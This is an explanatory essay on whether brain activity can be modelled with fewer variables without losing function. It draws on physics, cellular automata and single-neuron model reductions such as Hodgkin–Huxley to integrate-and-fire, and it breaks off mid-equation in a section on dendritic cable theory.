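# Can neural computation be coarse-grained without losing function, and at what level?

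## What it means to describe a brain at a coarser level

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables. A model of a patch of brain tissue may follow the proteins in every cell's membrane, reduce each cell to a single voltage, or keep only the average activity of many thousands of cells. Everyone who models the brain coarse-grains it to some degree, since nobody can simulate a brain atom by atom. Researchers disagree about how far one can go before the model stops computing what the brain computes. In *State of Brain Emulation*, a survey of efforts to model whole brains on computers, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the question of how much detail is necessary central and unresolved.

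### From input to spike

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends its own signal. Most inputs arrive on its dendrites, the branches that grow out of the cell body (the soma). The output leaves along the axon, a thin fibre that may be only a few millimetres long or, in the case of axons from the human spinal cord to the foot, about a metre. An axon meets the next cell at a synapse. At most synapses, the sending cell releases molecules that cross a tiny gap and act on the receiving cell. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *Nerve Cells*, put the number of inputs to a single human neuron at between 1 and about 100,000, depending on how elaborate its dendrites are.

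Signals inside the cell are electrical. At rest, the interior of a neuron sits about 65 millivolts below the exterior. Ion channels, protein pores in the membrane, shift this voltage by letting charged atoms flow in or out. An excitatory input raises it, typically by around 1 millivolt, and an inhibitory input lowers it. If the voltage climbs 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds and travels down the axon to the next synapses. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, estimates that reaching that threshold takes 20 to 50 input spikes within a short time window.

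All the spikes of one neuron look alike, so Gerstner and colleagues conclude that their shape carries no information and that only their number and timing matter. This is an argument for coarse-graining, because it means a modeller can replace each spike's voltage curve with the time it occurred.

The processing before a spike is harder to simplify. According to an introduction from Janelia, a neuroscience research campus, inputs first combine in the dendrites, and the resulting current then reaches the soma and the start of the axon, where further summing determines whether the cell fires. If dendrites do little more than add up their inputs, a modeller loses little by ignoring their shape. But dendrites can also produce NMDA spikes, which are local, self-amplifying voltage events that occur when nearby inputs arrive together. NMDA receptors, the ion channels that carry these spikes, open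 fully only when the membrane voltage is already raised. Where NMDA spikes occur, the effect of an input depends on its location and on the activity of neighbouring inputs.

### The ladder of descriptions

Models can represent individual molecules and their changing shapes, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether a faithful model would have to. Most work on detailed models starts one level higher, with ion channels. Gerstner and Kistler (2012), in *Detailed neuron models*, recount how Hodgkin and Huxley measured the currents through the membrane of the squid's giant axon and described them with differential equations. Even these equations leave out much detail, because they track the fraction of each type of channel that is open rather than the state of each protein.

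A compartmental model applies such equations to the whole branching cell. The modeller divides the neuron into many small, electrically coupled segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. This keeps the cell's shape but discards most of its internal chemistry and any voltage differences within a segment. *Multiscale Computations on Neural Networks* (2009) credits Rall with introducing the approach in 1959.

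A point neuron has no spatial extent and combines all its inputs in one place. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) describes this as assuming that the voltage is the same across the dendrites and the soma. A point neuron can still have ion channels. The integrate-and-fire model, which goes back to Lapicque in 1907, leaves those out too. Its voltage sums the input, leaks, and resets after crossing a threshold. A compartmental model with 500 segments, each with a voltage and ten channel variables, has 5,500 numbers to update at every time step, while the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron has one.

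A mean-field model replaces the equations of individual neurons with equations for the average activity of a population, so it no longer represents which neuron fired or when. *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (Destexhe, 2026) reviews a version whose variables are the mean firing rates of an excitatory and an inhibitory population, the way these rates fluctuate together, and a slow fatigue-like variable. This version keeps the population size as a parameter. *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025) covers a related family that omits the number of neurons, so the equations give the same trajectory for a small population as for a huge one, provided that quantities such as the mean number of synapses per neuron stay fixed.

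At the coarsest level, each brain region becomes one such population model, which reduces all the wiring inside the region to a few numbers, and anatomical data supply the connections between regions. These are called "whole-brain" models, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that they usually represent only the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term for models with at least 90% of a brain's neurons. Destexhe works at this level because the human brain has about 85 billion neurons and an estimated 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and Destexhe regards modeling all of them at single-neuron resolution as computationally infeasible. That is probably too strong for models with very simple neurons, since Zanichelli and colleagues cite feasibility runs on large computing clusters that approached the scale of the human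 brain.

The same tissue can be modeled at several levels of detail. Einevoll and colleagues give the example of a barrel column, a block of tens of thousands of neurons in a rat's cortex that mainly processes touch from one whisker. It can be modeled with compartmental neurons, with integrate-and-fire neurons, or with a handful of firing rates. They do not rank the three, and they warn that more biological detail does not by itself make a model more realistic. They do want the simpler models to be derivable from the detailed ones, or at least compatible with them, as physicists derive the gas laws from the motion of molecules. Whether neurons meet the conditions that make such derivations work in physics is a separate question.

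### Closure

Only some coarse descriptions are closed, meaning that their variables predict their own future without the details that were dropped. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates closure with a computer that executes the command c = a + b. The new value of c depends on a and b, and the state of the electrons in the transistors makes no further difference, so a programmer can ignore it.

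A system with three states, A, B1 and B2, shows what closure requires. At each time step, it moves from A to B1 or B2 with probability 0.2 each, and from either B1 or B2 to A with probability 0.3. Otherwise it stays where it is. If B1 and B2 are merged into a single state, B, the system moves from B to A with probability 0.3, whichever of the two states it was in. Knowing which one doesn't improve a forecast of whether the system will next be in A or B, so the merged description is closed. Mathematicians call states that can be merged this way lumpable.

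Now suppose B2 leads to A with probability 0.5 and everything else stays the same. An observer who sees the exact state forecasts a return to A with probability 0.3 from B1 and 0.5 from B2. For an observer who sees only A and B, the best forecast just after the system enters B is the average, 0.4. If the system is still in B one step later, the best forecast drops to about 0.38, because the system tends to leave B2 sooner and is now more likely to be in B1. After another step in B, it drops to about 0.37. The merged state no longer has a single exit probability, and although its history helps the coarse observer a little, their forecasts remain less accurate than those of the observer who sees the exact state.

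Rosas and colleagues turn this into an equation. Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Z is closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for every stretch of the future. A later paper, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), puts the same condition in words: for predicting the coarse future, the detailed past offers no advantage over the coarse past.

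Brains probably don't satisfy exact equality, but approximate equality is enough for most purposes. If the two probabilities in the example had been 0.30 and 0.31, the coarse forecast would have been off by at most 0.01 at any step. The usefulness of the coarse description then depends on how large the error is and whether it builds up over time.

Rosas and colleagues also prove that a closed description is useful for intervention as well as forecasting. Any intervention that affects the coarse variables can be specified at the coarse level, without checking how the details realise it. The proof guarantees this only for fully observed systems. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, so closure in real neural data is at best an informed guess.

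Closure is also too weak a requirement, because a description can be closed and compute nothing. If every state of a system is merged into one, the resulting description's future is perfectly predictable because it never changes. Rosas and colleagues raise the similar case of a closed description that keeps only a system's random noise.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) gives a neuron-like example of this trap. A cell has two branches with three inputs each. It fires with probability 0.06, plus 0.40 for each branch whose three inputs are all active together. Dehghani fits a model in which each input contributes separately to the output. The model captures 55.0% of the available information about the output for an observer who sees all six inputs, 81.3% for one who sees only the state of the two branches, and 98.9% for one who sees a single variable at the soma. The cell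 is the same in all three cases, but the coarser views contain less total information about the output. The part that depends on inputs arriving together disappears fastest, so what remains looks simple. A good fit by a point neuron is therefore weak evidence that the dendrites do nothing complicated.

### Three meanings of function

Anyone claiming closure has to say what the description is for. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) gives the general rule that, once a quantity to predict has been chosen, two detailed states are treated as the same whenever they lead to the same predictions for it. Choosing a different quantity changes which states are merged. For brains, three choices are common, and all three are called "function".

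Function can mean a neuron's spikes, in which case a good model fires when the real cell fires. It can also mean the activity of a population, such as the average firing rate of the excitatory cells in a patch of cortex, or behaviour and task performance, such as what an animal does or whether a system can recognise a face or hold a conversation.

A coarser description can preserve a population's average activity while losing the spikes of its individual cells. In a simulation described by Destexhe, researchers gave a brief pulse of excitation to a network of spiking point neurons in each of two states, which differed in the strength of the network's synaptic conductances. The network responded very differently in the two states. A mean-field model reproduced the average response of the excitatory cells in both, but it contains no individual cells and so cannot reproduce their spikes. The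 test involved no task, so it did not measure behaviour, and it compared the model with another simulation rather than with living tissue.

A model can also preserve behaviour without preserving any of the underlying mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model that has learned from one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly with nothing inside it that resembles the writer's neurons. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. A claim that a model preserves behaviour is therefore incomplete without the range of situations it covers, since the model may succeed in situations like those it learned from and fail just outside them.

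Spike-for-spike agreement may be too strict a standard for a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, point out that even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until two copies no longer match. Two perfect copies of a brain would also drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore count a copy as successful if it behaves within the range expected of the original under the same noise. By that standard, a model can keep the function without reproducing the exact spikes.

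### Why the level matters for AI forecasts

Some forecasts of AI progress compare computers with the brain, on the reasoning that a computer with as much computing power might be able to do the same tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, traces this approach to Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who forecast when hardware would match the brain's computing power. Carlsmith wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted an estimate of that power for a newer kind of forecast, about when it would become feasible to train AI systems of various sizes.

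The computation needed to simulate a brain is measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers) per second. To estimate it, one picks a level of description, counts the variables, and works out how much arithmetic it takes to keep them up to date. Each finer level adds variables and usually shortens the time step, which is why published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. In a forecasting model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the computing requirement depends explicitly on the levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom defined.

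Function here means task performance. Carlsmith's main method estimates the FLOP/s needed to simulate the brain's workings in just enough detail to do the tasks a brain can do, which is a looser demand than matching spikes. Carlsmith also points out that it is easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary. The same applies to evidence about levels of description. If brain-sized networks of point neurons could do what brains do, the FLOP/s needed to run them would be an upper bound on the requirement. A failure of point neurons to reproduce the spikes of real cells would not by itself raise the requirement, because the tasks might not depend on those spikes.

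## When coarse-graining works in physics, and when it fails

Physics has the best-understood cases in which a few variables replace a very large number, as well as failures with well-understood causes. Both suggest what to look for in neural tissue before expecting a coarse description of it to be closed.

### Gases and fluids

A cubic metre of air contains about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules. *Prediction* (2010) notes that each molecule's path is chaotic and becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet engineers can use the air's density, velocity and temperature at each point to forecast its flow, without tracking individual molecules.

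These quantities work because collisions cannot create or destroy mass, momentum or energy. *Lectures on non-equilibrium effective field theories and fluctuating hydrodynamics* (2018) sets out the argument. If something disturbs a non-conserved property in a region of gas, such as the way molecular speeds spread around their average, a few collisions there return it to normal. Extra energy has to move out of the region, which takes much longer if the region is large. So the non-conserved properties soon settle to values set by the local density, velocity and temperature, and a physicist can drop them.

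In air, according to *Gravity and a Geometrization of Turbulence* (2010), a molecule travels about a tenth of a micron between collisions at hundreds of metres per second, so it collides every few tenths of a nanosecond. A warm patch one centimetre across is 100,000 such distances wide. A molecule wandering at random needs roughly the square of that number of collisions, 10<sup>10</sup>, to cross it, which takes a few seconds. Collisions therefore settle the air locally billions of times faster than heat spreads across the patch, which is what the engineer wants to forecast. The fluid equations form a closed set when the distance between collisions is tiny compared with the size of the flow.

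Averaging helps too. Even a cube of air one micron wide holds about 25 million molecules. If they move independently, the number inside fluctuates by about one part in the square root of 25 million, or 0.02%.

*Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025) turns this reasoning into a mathematical derivation. It starts from Newton's laws for small hard spheres that bounce off one another and derives Boltzmann's equation, which describes the statistical distribution of their positions and velocities. It then derives the fluid equations in the limit where the collision rate goes to infinity. Real air only approaches that limit, but the size of the gap between scales indicates how good the approximation is.

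A coarse-grained description fails if it leaves out a slow variable. Near a critical point, where the difference between two phases such as liquid and gas vanishes, a non-conserved quantity can also become slow. *Hydrodynamics and critical slowing down* (2017) shows that the usual fluid equations then hold only while this quantity settles faster than sound waves oscillate. When it settles more slowly, the theory must include it as an extra variable. The fatigue-like variable in Destexhe's mean-field model plays a similar role, because fatigue builds up and fades too slowly for the current firing rates to determine it.

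### Block spins

The fluid equations assume that fluctuations are small at the scale of interest. Near a phase transition they are not small, and physicists need a different argument, the renormalization group. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disturbs them. At low temperatures most spins agree, which makes the material magnetic. At the critical temperature, where this overall agreement disappears, the grid contains aligned patches of every size, with smaller patches inside larger ones.

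The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of three by three spins, and replace each block with a single spin that takes the majority value.
2. Work out which interactions between the block spins would reproduce their statistics. These usually include some weak interactions between blocks that are not neighbours.
3. Shrink the picture threefold, so that blocks sit where single spins used to be, compare the new interactions with the old ones, and start again.

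Each round leaves a ninth as many spins and changes the interaction strengths. A small departure from the critical values is multiplied in each round by b<sup>y</sup>, where b is the block width, here 3, and y depends on the kind of departure. The departure grows if y is positive and shrinks if y is negative. In the two-dimensional Ising model, y is 1 for temperature, so a small distance from the critical temperature triples in each round. For a magnetic field, y is 15/8, and the effect grows almost eightfold. Almost every other microscopic detail has a negative y. A detail with y = −2 falls to a ninth of its strength in each round. After five rounds, each block covers 243 by 243 of the original spins, and the detail has less than one part in 50,000 of its original strength.

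This explains why very different materials behave alike near their critical points. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) note in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* that the same patch statistics describe magnets, liquids turning to gas, and pairs of liquids about to separate. Some researchers have applied the procedure to recordings of neurons, where no grid determines which cells belong in a block.

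### Which parameters still matter

Machta and colleagues measured this loss of detail directly. Their tool was the Fisher information matrix, g, which records how easily data could reveal a change in a model's parameters. If the parameters θ change by small amounts dθ, the distance between the old and new predictions is

ds² = Σ g<sub>μν</sub> dθ<sup>μ</sup> dθ<sup>ν</sup>

If the distance between two models is large, a few observations are enough to tell them apart. Some combinations of parameters are "stiff", meaning a small change in them visibly alters the predictions. Others are "sloppy" and can change a great deal with almost no effect on the predictions.

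One test case was a particle on a line that, at each time step, stays put or hops up to three sites in either direction, with seven adjustable probabilities. After one step, each probability can be estimated equally well from the distribution of particles. After several steps, the distribution depends mainly on three combinations of the probabilities, which set the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and the rate at which they spread. Measuring any other combination takes more and more data as time passes. These three quantities correspond to the terms of the standard diffusion equation, which works for smoke and for sugar in water because the other combinations have little effect after many steps.

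The other was an Ising model with 13 parameters on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical temperature. Machta and colleagues observed all the spins, then half of them in a checkerboard pattern, then half of those, and so on. As they observed fewer spins, two combinations of parameters stayed easy to measure, the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature, while the others became harder to measure. With all the spins visible, the other parameters still mattered, and they note that at that scale the simple Ising model describes even a magnet poorly. So whether a simple model is enough depends on the question as well as the material.

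They found the same wide spread between stiff and sloppy combinations of parameters in models from other sciences, including one of signalling inside cells. But they say that many of these fields lack a clear gap between scales, so nobody can coarsen the models systematically as in physics. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's states from compressing its parameters. A detailed neuron model might produce the same spikes for many different densities of ion channels, yet still need all its segments to produce them. This insensitivity means a modeller has to measure less, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to run the model.

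### Searching for a coarse rule

Magnets and gases are favourable cases. To see how common coarse descriptions are in general, Israeli and Goldenfeld checked every member of a large family of simple systems, the elementary cellular automata, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). Each automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. Some give dull patterns, others look random, and rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can.

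The search works as follows. Group the cells into blocks of N, and choose a way to turn each block into one coarse cell. Then run the original automaton for N steps from every possible starting pattern of three adjacent blocks. If two starting patterns look the same in coarse form, the middle block must also look the same in coarse form afterwards. If this fails even once, that choice is useless and the search moves on to another. If it always holds, the coarse cells follow a rule of their own. In symbols, with P for the translation into coarse cells, f for the original rule and g for the coarse one,

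P(f applied N times to a) = g(P(a))

for every starting pattern a. This is exact closure, with no approximation allowed.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained rules for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Rule 146, for example, produces a random-looking texture. If each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only when all three are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are also black. This predicts exactly how solid black regions shrink, but it leaves out the texture between them. Changing a few cells in that texture can alter the detailed pattern without limit while the coarse pattern stays the same.

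Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic in which black cells are cars that move right when the next space is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld found that pairs of cells can be reduced to three states (empty, half full and full). The resulting rule tracks traffic jams without tracking every car.

The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with the variants that come from swapping left and right or black and white. They suspected that they had failed only for lack of computing power. There are 2 to the power 2<sup>N</sup> ways to translate blocks of N cells into two colours, about 10<sup>38</sup> for blocks of seven, and they could try them all only up to blocks of four. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular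 Automata*, found a way to discard most candidates early and completed the two-colour search up to blocks of seven, but they could not coarse-grain any of the 16 either. It is still unknown whether any of them can be coarse-grained at all.

Rule 110, which can perform any computation, was among the 240. There is no general shortcut for predicting such a system, so finding its exact state after a million steps takes about a million steps' worth of work. Rule 110 still has a predictable coarse description, which shows that computational power does not rule out coarse-graining. But this description carries almost no information. The pattern 01010 can never arise under rule 110, so if a coarse cell is black only for that pattern, every coarse cell is white after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld also coarse-grained another universal automaton, with 14 colours, to a 4-colour rule that copies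 each cell unchanged. This rule captures three kinds of lasting structure but misses the more complicated ones.

Neither result preserves the computation. Merging only blocks whose differences have no lasting effect on rule 110 gave modest savings, removing 1 of 64 block states for blocks of six cells and 1,131 of 4,096 for blocks of twelve. Anyone simplifying a brain would want this kind of merging, which keeps all the long-run behaviour, or a good argument that the discarded behaviour doesn't matter for the task.

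### Chaos, turbulence and glasses

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 3.3 days. Coarse-graining can still work in chaotic systems. Air molecules move chaotically, for example, but air is predictable in bulk. Coarse predictions become unreliable when the errors reach the coarse variables, as they do in weather forecasts. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a system with two separate regions of chaotic motion. A coarse description that gives only the region the system is in can stay correct indefinitely, although nobody could forecast the exact path within that region.

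Turbulence lacks the gap between scales that makes ordinary fluid equations work. Large eddies break up into ever smaller ones until friction within the fluid stops them. Plus Maths' *Maths in a minute* notes that measured velocities can differ greatly between points very close together. By a standard scaling argument, the ratio of the largest eddy size to the smallest grows as the ¾ power of the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly motion outweighs friction. At a Reynolds number of one million, the ratio is about 30,000, so a three-dimensional simulation of every eddy needs about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> grid points.

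Averaging is difficult because the equations contain products of velocities. Write the velocity u as an average U plus a fluctuation u′. The average of u² is then U² plus the average of u′², which is a new unknown. An equation for that unknown contains the average of u′³, and so on without end. Engineers stop this sequence by guessing a formula, for example one that treats small eddies as extra friction, and tuning its coefficients to experiments. They call the formula a closure, but it is a fit and does not make the equations closed in the exact sense used here for other systems. It can be very useful for flows similar to those used to tune it, but it is not guaranteed to work for others. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, quotes Justin Beroz, the head of a company specialising in turbulence, who says that about half the time and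 cost of developing an aircraft goes into physical prototypes and wind tunnels because the software is poor.

Coarse-graining fails in glasses for another reason. When a liquid cools fast enough, its molecules get stuck before they can settle into an orderly arrangement. Properties that relax almost at once in a liquid may take years to relax in a glass, so the glass retains traces of how it was cooled. If researchers bring a polymer glass to the same temperature, pressure and volume as a sample in equilibrium, the equilibrium sample stays as it is, but the glass swells and then shrinks back. These three variables therefore don't give a closed description, because their current values don't determine how a sample will change. Adding a single slow variable, as physicists do near a critical point, helps only partly, because a glass has many relaxation processes running at very different speeds.

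### Equations that leave their own range

The fluid equations can also break down on their own. The Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid's molecules coarsely, as a continuous substance. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow of constant density could "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof, in which a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner thread, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof passed a formal check in the programming language Lean.

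A related proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, for fluids without friction and again with a smooth outside force, shows how such a breakdown can build up. Tao (2026) explains that the large-scale motion amplifies small waves exponentially until they take over, and the process repeats with smaller waves. The small waves barely affect the large ones. By 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had used AI heavily to prove blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. They numerically built an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then showed that an exact solution lies nearby.

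The derivation of the fluid equations assumes that everything of interest is much larger than the distance molecules travel between collisions. A vortex that starts out large enough eventually violates this assumption if it keeps shrinking. The assumption of constant density probably fails sooner, as the flow approaches the speed of sound. OpenAI notes that following the vortex further would require tracking each particle. In Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*, the fluid dynamicist Pedram Hassanzadeh says that a singularity in an equation is a sign that some physics is missing.

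These are special solutions. In OpenAI's flow, several terms have to become enormous and cancel almost perfectly, and Kovac calls the scenario so contrived that it almost certainly has no direct bearing on real systems. Aircraft designers have no reason to give up the equations. Brain models raise a similar but milder worry. Equations for a population's average activity may pass tests on ordinary activity and still drive that activity into a state where the averaging no longer holds, and the tests would not reveal the problem beforehand.

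### Levels by design and by evolution

The digital computer is the clearest case of a machine built to be coarse-grained, because its logic gates remove noise from the signals they receive. Suppose a circuit runs at 1 volt, and a gate treats any input below 0.3 volts as a 0 and any above 0.7 as a 1. If the gate's output always lies within 0.1 volts of 0 or 1, the next gate can tolerate another 0.2 volts of noise. An analogue circuit that passed on its input unchanged would accumulate the noise of every stage. With a random error of 0.01 volts at each stage, it would be off by about 0.1 volts after a hundred stages and by about 10 after a million. The programmer in Rosas and colleagues' example can ignore the electrons because each gate restores the signal. Designers have to work to make this possible, and it sometimes fails. In some memory chips, reading one row of cells very rapidly can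 flip bits in the rows next to it.

Neurons also partly restore their signals. A spike regenerates as it travels, so its height is about the same at the end of a long axon as at the start. Nothing comparable restores its timing, and the graded voltages in dendrites generally fade with distance.

In 1962, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect levels in evolved systems such as the brain, as well as in designed ones. He argued that such systems tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem and subsystems interact weakly with each other. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms divided into poorly insulated cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Within a room, each cubicle's temperature moves towards its neighbour's at a rate of 1 per hour times the difference between them. Each cubicle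 also exchanges heat with one in the other room, at 0.01 per hour. Differences within a room then halve in about 20 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature, so a forecaster needs only one temperature per room.

Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to argue that evolution favours this structure. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and anything unfinished falls apart when the maker is interrupted. If the chance of interruption is 1% for each part added, a maker who assembles all 1,000 parts at once finishes about one attempt in 23,000. A maker who first builds stable ten-part units finishes about 90% of them. Evolution could likewise have built complex organisms faster from parts that were already stable.

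The argument makes it plausible that the brain has levels, but doesn't identify them. A neuron may receive many thousands of inputs, so its links to other cells may not be weak compared with the links inside it. Relying on a useful molecular detail also has no obvious evolutionary disadvantage, whereas a chip designer who relied on one would have to explain it to every programmer.

### Conditions to check in a brain

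These cases yield four conditions that make a closed coarse description likely. Neurons meet them only in part.

| Condition | Where it holds | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between fast and slow processes | Air: collisions are billions of times faster than the spread of a warm patch | Spikes last 1 to 2 milliseconds, a cell's voltage typically changes over about 10, and many brain rhythms have periods of 10 to 100 |
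| Conserved or otherwise slow quantities | Mass, momentum and energy in a fluid | Nothing conserves the number of spikes, though fatigue and some other variables are slow |
| Averaging over many similar parts | Molecules of air | Numbers are large, but cells differ in type and wiring, and they do not act independently |
| Noise restored at each stage | Logic gates | Restored for the height of a spike, not for its timing |

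It may still be possible to coarse-grain a brain that fails some of these conditions. The cellular automata generally have no conserved quantities and no gap between scales, yet 240 of them have an exact coarse rule, though sometimes a trivial one. Meeting the conditions for one kind of function also does not establish that coarse-graining preserves the others.

An analogy with physics is therefore weak evidence about brains. It does refute two general arguments, that a system as complex as a brain can't have a simple description and that a system with so many parts must have one. But physicists trust the fluid equations because they can derive them and can estimate the error from a measurable ratio, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the size of the flow. An argument that neurons can be simplified in the same way would need a comparable ratio, measured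 in real cells.

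## Simplifying a single neuron by mathematics

Single neurons do offer a few ratios of this kind. Some ion channels react many times faster than others, and modellers can use a membrane's electrical constants to calculate how far a steady voltage spreads along a dendrite. They use both facts to simplify their models of a cell. The function they try to preserve is the cell's spikes, or the voltage at the soma that leads to them.

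### From four variables to two

In its simplest form, the Hodgkin–Huxley model treats the cell as a single point with a voltage V and three gating variables, m, h and n, which run from 0 to 1:

C dV/dt = −G<sub>L</sub>(V − E<sub>L</sub>) − G<sub>Na</sub> m³h (V − E<sub>Na</sub>) − G<sub>K</sub> n⁴ (V − E<sub>K</sub>) + I

dm/dt = (m<sub>∞</sub>(V) − m) / τ<sub>m</sub>(V), and likewise for h and n.

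C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the input current. The three currents on the right flow through leak, sodium and potassium channels. Each G is the conductance with every gate open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. If the voltage were constant, m would settle at m<sub>∞</sub>(V) with a time constant of τ<sub>m</sub>(V). When V rises, m grows first, so sodium flows in and pushes V higher. The slower gates then end the spike as h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and n rises, which lets potassium out.

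*Low-dimensional models of single neurons* (Chialva, González Boscá and Rotstein, 2023) reviews ways of reducing the number of variables in this system. The usual first step is to set m to its equilibrium value m<sub>∞</sub>(V) at every moment, which removes one variable. With Hodgkin and Huxley's original constants, m has a time constant of about 0.24 milliseconds at rest, compared with 5.5 for n and 8.5 for h. This 20- to 35-fold gap is useful but tiny compared with the billions-fold gap in air. The approximation is worst during the upstroke of the spike, when the voltage changes about as fast as m can follow.

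Both n and h are necessary for the model to spike, so a modeller cannot drop either of them as well. The two can instead be merged into one variable. The chapter *Dimensionality Reduction and Phase Plane Analysis* of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* plots n and h against each other during a spike, and the points stay close to the straight line h = b − an. The modeller can therefore project each point onto the line and keep only its position, w = b − h = an. The line passes through the resting state, so the merger causes no error while the cell is silent. It does cause an error during a spike, and no ratio of time scales bounds that error. The only way to learn its size is to run both models and compare them.

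What remains is a voltage V and a slower recovery variable w. In the early 1960s, according to WhyDoMath's *More About the Math*, Richard FitzHugh and a group around J. Nagumo independently asked whether fewer equations could describe a spike. The FitzHugh–Nagumo model keeps the two roles and throws away the ion channels:

τ du/dt = u − u³/3 − w + RI

τ<sub>w</sub> dw/dt = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>u − w

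Here u is the voltage, though not in millivolts, and R is a resistance. When u is near zero, it amplifies itself, and when it is large, the cubic term limits it, so u tends to jump between a low range and a high one. After an upward jump, w rises slowly until it brings u back down. The model produces sharp, repeated pulses and explains why they occur. Its coefficients aren't derived from the properties of a membrane, so it can't predict when a particular cell will fire until it is fitted to that cell.

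### From two variables to a reset

Gerstner, in *Biological Modeling of Neural Networks*, a lecture course, takes the two-variable model down to one. If w is slow, it barely moves while the voltage climbs towards a spike, so one can freeze it at its resting value. Past the point of no return, the modeller replaces the stereotyped spike with its time and a reset of the voltage. With a straight line in place of the remaining curve, this is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

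τ dV/dt = −(V − E<sub>L</sub>) + RI, and when V reaches the threshold, record a spike and set V to its reset value.

According to the same chapter of *Neuronal Dynamics*, the fixed threshold is an approximation, because the voltage at which a cell fires depends on whether the input is a short pulse, a constant current or a slow ramp. Freezing w also removes the after-effects of earlier spikes, so many integrate-and-fire models include a slow fatigue variable to restore them.

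Chialva and colleagues require a reduction to preserve the way a cell starts to fire as its input grows. Type I cells can start firing at arbitrarily low rates, while type II cells, including the squid-axon model, jump from silence to a definite rate. A leaky integrate-and-fire cell with τ = 10 milliseconds, a reset to rest and a threshold 20 millivolts above rest fires every 16 milliseconds if its input would eventually raise the voltage by 25 millivolts, and every 53 milliseconds if the input would raise it by 20.1. The interval grows without limit as this value approaches 20 millivolts, so the cell is type I. Reducing the Hodgkin–Huxley squid model all the way to leaky integrate-and-fire therefore changes a property that the reduction was supposed to keep. The reduction distorts the onset of firing less in a cell that was type I to begin with.

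### Voltage along a branch

All of this happens at one point. Along a dendrite, current flows down the inside of the branch, leaks out through the membrane or charges it up. If the membrane has no voltage-dependent channels (a "passive" membrane), the balance gives the cable equation,

λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V, with λ = √(d R<sub>m</sub> / 4R<sub>a</sub>) and τ = R<sub>m</sub>C<sub>m</sub>,

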